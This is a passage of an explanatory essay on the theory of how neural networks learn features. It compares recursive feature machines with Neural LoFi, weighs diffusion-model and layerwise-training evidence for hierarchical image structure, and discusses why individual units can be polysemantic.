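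This relation alone can't predict features, because calculating the AGOP requires the trained network f. Recursive feature machines avoid this problem by starting with a simpler predictor. They fit a kernel method to the data, calculate the AGOP of the result, and use it to change how the kernel measures similarity, so that differences along important directions count for more. Then they refit the kernel method and repeat the process. In the two-pixel example, the adjusted measure would treat the light and dark uniform patches as identical, since they differ only in brightness.

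According to Dandi and colleagues, convolutional versions of this method also recover filters resembling edge detectors, as well as deeper visual features. We therefore can't use edge filters to decide between the two theories. It is more useful to compare how much data each method needs before it finds any features.

A recursive feature machine can only find a direction that its first predictor already uses. For a target that is a quadratic function of a few hidden directions among d Gaussian inputs, the kernel method has to estimate about d²/2 coefficients. Dandi and colleagues prove that if the number of examples grows more slowly than d², the share of the AGOP that lies along the hidden directions shrinks to zero as d increases. Neural LoFi needs only slightly more than d log d examples. For d = 1,000 and ignoring constants, that is about 7,000 examples instead of a million.

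Both methods start from nearly the same estimates of the coefficients, but they treat the noise differently. With 100,000 examples and a signal of size 1, the noise in all the coefficients together has a size of about 2.2, more than twice the size of the signal. But it is spread over so many directions that no single one contains more than about 0.3. Neural LoFi keeps only the directions that stand out, whereas the full AGOP includes all of them.

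The advantage therefore comes largely from discarding the weaker eigenvectors. The proof leaves open whether a recursive feature machine could do much better if it discarded them too. It also covers only the first update, with a kernel restricted to quadratic functions. For the deeper version of the method on hierarchical polynomials, Dandi and colleagues prove that the first kernel fit fails below a similar threshold. They expect the features to fail too, but haven't proved this.

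### A mechanics of learning

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that results like these are the beginnings of a general theory, which they named learning mechanics. They expect it to resemble physics more than classical learning theory. Valiant's framework requires guarantees that hold in the worst case, whereas learning mechanics would predict what usually happens, mainly for coarse quantities that summarise many weights or examples. The gas laws are similar in that they relate pressure to temperature without tracking individual molecules.

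One argument for optimism is that researchers know the equation that updates the weights and can record every weight, activation and gradient during training. These interact in complex ways, but some coarse quantities still behave simply. For example, sharpness is the steepest curvature of the loss around the current weights. When gradient descent uses the whole dataset at each step with step size η, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η (200 for η = 0.01) and then stays close to that value.

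Neural collapse, another example, concerns representations. Late in a classifier's training, the last hidden layer's activations for each class gather around that class's average, and the averages form a regular shape, such as an equilateral triangle when there are three classes.

These laws are precise and easy to test, but they reveal little about the features in a particular network. The triangle is the same whether the classes are dogs, cars and birds or three kinds of fish, and whether the network recognises dogs by their snouts or by the grass around them. Simon and colleagues concede that a mechanics of learning would be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning" by itself. They leave those questions to mechanistic interpretability, the study of features and circuits in trained networks, and compare the two fields to physics and biology.

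This division of labour is reasonable, but it makes the title *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* sound more ambitious than the paper's programme. A law about sharpness can't be used to find out whether a network contains a circuit for dogs' heads. Many of the laws also describe regularities that experimenters had already found. The clearest practical success is a rule for transferring settings such as the learning rate from small networks to large ones, but it doesn't identify any features.

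Simon and colleagues reply that the theory could still help by testing the assumptions behind interpretability research, such as the idea that features correspond to directions in a layer's activations. Neural LoFi shows how this might work, because it selects directions rather than individual units and derives that choice from an approximation to training. It also predicts particular directions in each layer for a given dataset, which makes it more specific than a law about sharpness or collapse.

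A predicted direction is a list of weights, so Dandi and colleagues had to display the filters and look at them, as Zeiler and Fergus did in 2013, to find out that one detects colour or edges. Neural LoFi can calculate that edges correlate with the difference between animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, but it takes the images as given, so it doesn't explain why photographs have that structure. Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among the problems that learning mechanics has yet to solve.

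## Do real images and ordinary training meet the conditions of the theorems?

A theorem about an artificial hierarchy can explain how networks learn from photographs only if photographs have a similar hierarchy and ordinary training resembles the procedure in the proof. There is fairly good evidence that images have a hierarchy of some kind. The evidence on training one layer at a time is mixed, and standard image datasets lack the labels that Daniely's theorem requires.

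### Adding noise to a leopard

Diffusion models can reveal how the features of an image depend on one another. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added noise to ImageNet photographs for t steps, then used a diffusion model to remove it. An image becomes pure noise after T = 1,000 steps. The restored image is almost the same as the original when t is small, and unrelated to it when t = T.

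At low noise, only details changed, such as a leopard's eyes. At about half the full number of steps, the class of the image changed abruptly, but parts of the original often survived in the new object. The leopard turned into a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and into a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. In another example, the armrests of a sofa took their shape from a car's headlights.

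To measure this effect, the researchers passed 10,000 photographs and their restored versions through ConvNeXt, an ImageNet classifier. They compared the two representations in each layer by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of activations point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. The similarity of the final class scores dropped sharply near T/2. In the early layers, similarity began to fall sooner but fell smoothly, and beyond the threshold it was higher than in any other layer. Three ResNets showed the same pattern.

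The random hierarchy model predicts this crossover. Take a version with 32 symbols per level, where each symbol has eight possible pairs below it. Only 256 of the 1,024 conceivable pairs are allowed, so one symbol in a pair helps to correct errors in the other. Let p be the average probability that an ideal denoiser assigns to the correct symbol at one level. Sclocchi and colleagues' approximation for the level above is then

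p′ = [p² + 0.007(1 − p²)] / [p² + 0.25(1 − p²)]

If p starts at 0.4, it rises to 0.45, 0.51 and 0.60 over the next three levels and reaches 0.99 after ten. If it starts at 0.2, it falls to 0.17, 0.13 and 0.09, and after ten levels it is 0.03, which is no better than guessing among 32 symbols. The threshold between rising and falling is about 0.29. Near this point, a little more noise makes the class unrecoverable, although the denoiser still recovers individual input symbols far more often than chance.

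### What else could produce this pattern?

*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, calls the combination of an abrupt class change and smoothly varying details a signature of hierarchical data. The abrupt change alone does not show that data are hierarchical, because it also occurred when Sclocchi and colleagues repeated their experiment on two Gaussian clusters, which have no parts. The class still changed at a characteristic noise level, but every layer of the network trained on these clusters followed the class, so the curves did not cross.

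Liu, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026) why a sudden change doesn't require a hierarchy. The class can influence every region of an image directly, without intermediate parts. In a collection of zebra and leopard images, for example, stripes in one region predict stripes in a distant one because both depend on the species. If the class is a common cause of this kind and the classes are far enough apart, the range of noise levels over which the class becomes uncertain shrinks to a point as images get larger.

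The data could also form a hierarchy of categories, with clusters that contain smaller clusters, as animals include dogs and dogs include Samoyeds. According to *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026), such data would have several transitions. Noise would erase the finest distinctions first, so this structure doesn't explain why small features outlast the class.

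The case for a hierarchy of parts therefore depends on the surviving features, but even these could come from flat data. Suppose an image has a class, worth +1 or −1, and an unrelated background colour with a standard deviation of 10. After noise with a standard deviation of 3 is added, an ideal denoiser restores the original class about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, while the restored colour still has a correlation of 0.92 with the original. Large areas of colour in photographs could survive in the same way, simply because they vary more than the details that identify the class.

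A follow-up experiment makes this explanation less likely to be complete. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) divided ImageNet images into 49 patches and measured which patches changed together. In the random hierarchy model, changing a symbol high in the tree changes everything below it, so large blocks should change together near the class threshold. Large blocks did change together in the photographs, and they were largest at 0.6T to 0.7T. In random images with correlated pixels but no hierarchy, the blocks kept growing until the noise reached its maximum.

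This control rules out correlated pixels as the sole cause, but its data had no classes. In a flat collection of many classes, patches might also change together near the threshold, where some restored images keep their class and others lose it. At higher noise, nearly all restored images would lose their class, so this source of correlation would fade. A control with both many classes and correlated pixels would be a better test.

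Both experiments also rely on trained networks. The first uses the layers of a classifier as a proxy for the levels of the hierarchy, because nobody has an independent list of the true levels in a photograph. The results support the assumption that images combine reusable features into objects, but they do not show that images follow the rules of the random hierarchy model.

Some of those rules are clearly too simple. In the model, how one symbol is drawn doesn't depend on how the others are drawn, so a dog's two ears could have different colours, whereas real ears usually match. The model also assumes a tree, but Sclocchi and colleagues note that wavelets, a common way of describing images at several scales, give a structure that is not a tree. This mismatch could come from the images or from the wavelets. The evidence therefore supports a hierarchy in general, but there is no direct evidence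 for the fixed tree or the independent choices in the theorem of Ren and colleagues.

### Training one layer at a time on ImageNet

The theorem of Ren and colleagues also assumes that each layer is trained before the next is added. In *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018) trained networks this way on real photographs. They attached a temporary classifier to the newest layer, trained the two together on the labels, froze the layer and moved on to the next. They kept the last classifier as the top of the finished network.

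In the simplest version, the temporary classifier was linear. In other versions it had one or two convolutional layers of its own.

| Network | Training | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | End-to-end | 56.5% |
| Eight trained layers | Layerwise, linear classifiers | 58.1% |
| Eight trained layers | Layerwise, one extra layer in each classifier | 65.7% |
| Eight trained layers | Layerwise, two extra layers in each classifier | 69.7% |
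| VGG-11 | Layerwise, mostly with two extra layers | 67.6% |
| VGG-11 | End-to-end | 67.9% |
| ResNet-152 | End-to-end | 78.3% |

The simplest version is closest to the theorem. Its top-5 accuracy rose from about 23% after the first layer to almost 80% after the last, so later layers built on frozen ones. This is better than Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments would suggest, since their layerwise networks stopped improving after about three layers.

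The near-tie on VGG-11 is more impressive, but it is weaker evidence for strict layerwise training. Most layers were trained together with two temporary layers above them, so the error signal could adjust a layer's features to suit the processing that followed. End-to-end training makes the same kind of correction across the whole network.

Belilovsky and colleagues also measured how well a linear classifier could separate the categories at each depth. When the temporary classifiers used in training were linear, this accuracy rose quickly in the first few layers and then levelled off. When they were deeper, it rose more slowly at first but ended higher. Training every layer to be useful immediately can therefore leave less for later layers to build on.

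Widening the network helps reduce this problem. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 without labels, then tested how well the representations separated the categories. Widening a four-layer network 32-fold improved accuracy by 14.8 percentage points with layerwise training and by 8.0 with end-to-end training. At that width the layerwise network was better in all three runs, though partly because the end-to-end network got worse late in training. In eight-layer networks, layerwise training came close to end-to-end training at the greatest width tested but did not overtake it.

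These results fit the theorem of Ren and colleagues fairly well, because the theorem also assumes very wide layers. Wide layers can keep information that is not yet useful, some of which narrow layers would have to discard. But the experiment used small images and shallow networks, so it doesn't show that width would close the gap in a network as deep as ResNet-152.

Layerwise training more clearly worsens predictions in language models. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) split transformers into two or four blocks and let no error signal pass between them. In a model with 400 million weights, the simplest four-block version assigned about 11% less probability to the correct next token, on average, than end-to-end training did. The best version narrowed the gap to about 6%. In a smaller model, the first block alone predicted almost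 as well as all the blocks together. Each setting had only one training run, but the gap grew with the number of blocks in every version tested.

Good evidence therefore supports the assumption that layerwise training can build useful features in moderately deep image networks, but the stronger assumption that lower layers need no correction from upper ones fails in many networks of ordinary width.

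### Which layers settle first?

Even when all layers train together, the lower ones might finish first. In 2017, Maithra Raghu and colleagues compared each layer's representation during training with its final one, and found that lower layers generally reached their final form earlier. Zeiler and Fergus saw the same order in their pictures, but this comparison doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of an image.

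*Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) also reports a layer-by-layer progression under end-to-end training, and concludes that backpropagation implicitly trains the layers one at a time. But even if a lower layer settles first, corrections from the layers above may have shaped its final form.

Researchers have to remove the corrections to tell these possibilities apart. Allen-Zhu and Li did this by freezing lower layers they had trained alone, and accuracy fell. The measurements support the order in which the theorems build features, but they don't support treating the lower layers as independent of the upper ones. Neural LoFi's features also appeared in clean steps only when the layers trained separately.

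### Labels at every level

Daniely's theorem avoids this difficulty by giving the lower layers their own labels. Daniely argues that people supply such labels unintentionally, and describes the internet as a huge collection of them, from very simple to very complex.

This argument doesn't fit ImageNet. Its 1,000 categories distinguish many kinds of object but don't include most of the features inside those objects. Grouping Samoyeds with other dogs, and dogs with other animals, produces broader categories rather than simpler parts.

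The theorem also assumes that a missing label means the property is absent. If "fur" and "ear" were on the list of labels, a photograph labelled only "Samoyed" would train the network to predict that Samoyeds have neither. To prevent this, an annotator would have to check every photograph for every label, including labels for curved lines and dark regions.

Captions come closer to what Daniely describes, because they can describe colours, parts and whole scenes. A caption such as "a white dog with pointed ears" labels several levels at once. But people rarely mention edges or textures in captions, and they leave out most of what is in the picture. Daniely doesn't measure how varied such labels are in a real dataset.

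Networks also learn edge filters without labels, so they don't need labels for the lowest level. ImageNet doesn't meet the assumption of complete labels. For captions and internet text, no one has measured whether the labels form a suitable hierarchy.

### Predicting hidden representations

A network can also create its own intermediate targets by learning to predict its latents (its internal representations). Korchinski and colleagues extend their theory of this approach to data2vec, an existing training method that doesn't build the levels explicitly.

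Data2vec uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The student receives an input with some of its symbols hidden, while the teacher receives the whole input. At each hidden position, the student predicts the average of the activations in the teacher's last few layers. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's, so the targets change as the student learns.

At first, the teacher's activations mostly reflect the input symbols. To predict a hidden symbol, the student learns which nearby pairs are interchangeable, such as 2 7 and 6 3, which both stand for c. Once the teacher has learned this too, its activations at a hidden position also indicate which symbol lies one level up. The student can then predict that higher-level symbol from its neighbours at the same level, and in doing so it learns the next set of rules.

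As in the clustering algorithm, each prediction's input and target move up the tree together, so adding levels requires almost no extra data.

For a tree with four levels, 16 symbols per level and four rules per symbol (m = 4), data2vec should in theory need about 16 × 4³ = 1,024 examples, and predicting hidden input symbols about 16 × 4⁵ = 16,384, ignoring constants. In experiments on four-level trees, the number of examples data2vec needed grew as m^2.8, close to the predicted m³. Transformers of the same size that predicted input symbols followed the steeper m⁵ formula. With more data, data2vec's representations of interchangeable strings also moved closer together at every level below the label.

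The argument for data2vec isn't a complete proof because it rests on two assumptions. The first, which Korchinski and colleagues checked numerically, is that the teacher's activations contain, in a simple form, the symbols already learned. The second is that gradient descent finds any correlation that stands out from sampling noise. Korchinski and colleagues also found that their own network, which has a separate module for each level, needed no more data when they blocked the error signal between modules, so a good local target can replace the error signal from higher modules on this kind of data.

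Predicting latents therefore removes the need for labels at every level, at least in the random hierarchy model. We lack the corresponding evidence for photographs. DINOv2, one of the models that Ramtoula and colleagues visualised, also learns by matching a teacher's representations. Its features become more complex with depth, but that doesn't show that it needs less data or recovers the true levels of an image. A direct test would train the same image network on both kinds of target and compare how accuracy improves with the number of photographs.

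### The right subspace but unreadable units

Even if training recovers the right features, the pictures may not show them, because they usually show single units. Many theorems guarantee only that a layer contains the right subspace, meaning the set of all weighted mixtures of the features, so a single unit may respond to a mixture rather than to one feature.

Let a be the strength of a snout in an image and b the strength of a wheel. A layer with two units could represent them separately, with u₁ = a and u₂ = b. Rotating this representation by 45 degrees gives

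u₁ = 0.71a + 0.71b

u₂ = −0.71a + 0.71b

A snout alone now produces the activations (0.71, −0.71), and a wheel alone produces (0.71, 0.71). The next layer can recover the original features exactly:

a = 0.71u₁ − 0.71u₂

b = 0.71u₁ + 0.71u₂

The rotated layer has lost no information and spans the same subspace. But a picture of the first unit would mix snouts with wheels, and a picture of the second would show a wheel without revealing that snouts suppress it. These units are polysemantic even though the layer has room for one unit per feature, so superposition isn't the cause.

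Spectral methods can sometimes recover individual directions as well as the subspace they span. If two features have clearly different eigenvalues, the matrix determines a direction for each. If the eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of the two directions fits equally well, and if they are nearly equal, noise can mix the directions. Neural LoFi then passes the features through units with random weights, so its units mix features even when it has found the right directions.

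The proof for the random hierarchy model has a different mismatch. In the network of Ren and colleagues, each layer outputs a list of label probabilities, and only the whole list identifies a hidden symbol. A single unit gives one entry, such as the probability of "dog", which may be the same for several symbols. Pictures of units in the bottom layer would therefore show evidence for labels such as "dog" and "cat" rather than a separate part for each unit. Ren and colleagues point out that recovering the exact rules from inputs and labels is impossible in general.

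The clustering algorithm of Korchinski and colleagues comes closer to explaining the feature visualisations, because each cluster corresponds to one hidden symbol. The algorithm only numbers the symbols and can't name them, but a viewer could still recognise the cluster for fur. Photographs, however, may not have such a definite set of symbols. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, expect no single correct way to divide a network's features by scale. Their example is a sparse autoencoder whose "scientist" feature splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and others when the autoencoder is made larger.

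Training does make some units readable, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1. ReLUs may contribute to this because they set negative activations to zero one unit at a time, so rotating a layer generally changes what the network computes. But the theorems don't establish that this aligns features with units. InceptionV1 also contains many polysemantic units, and Gorton found some of its curve features only by looking for directions instead of units.
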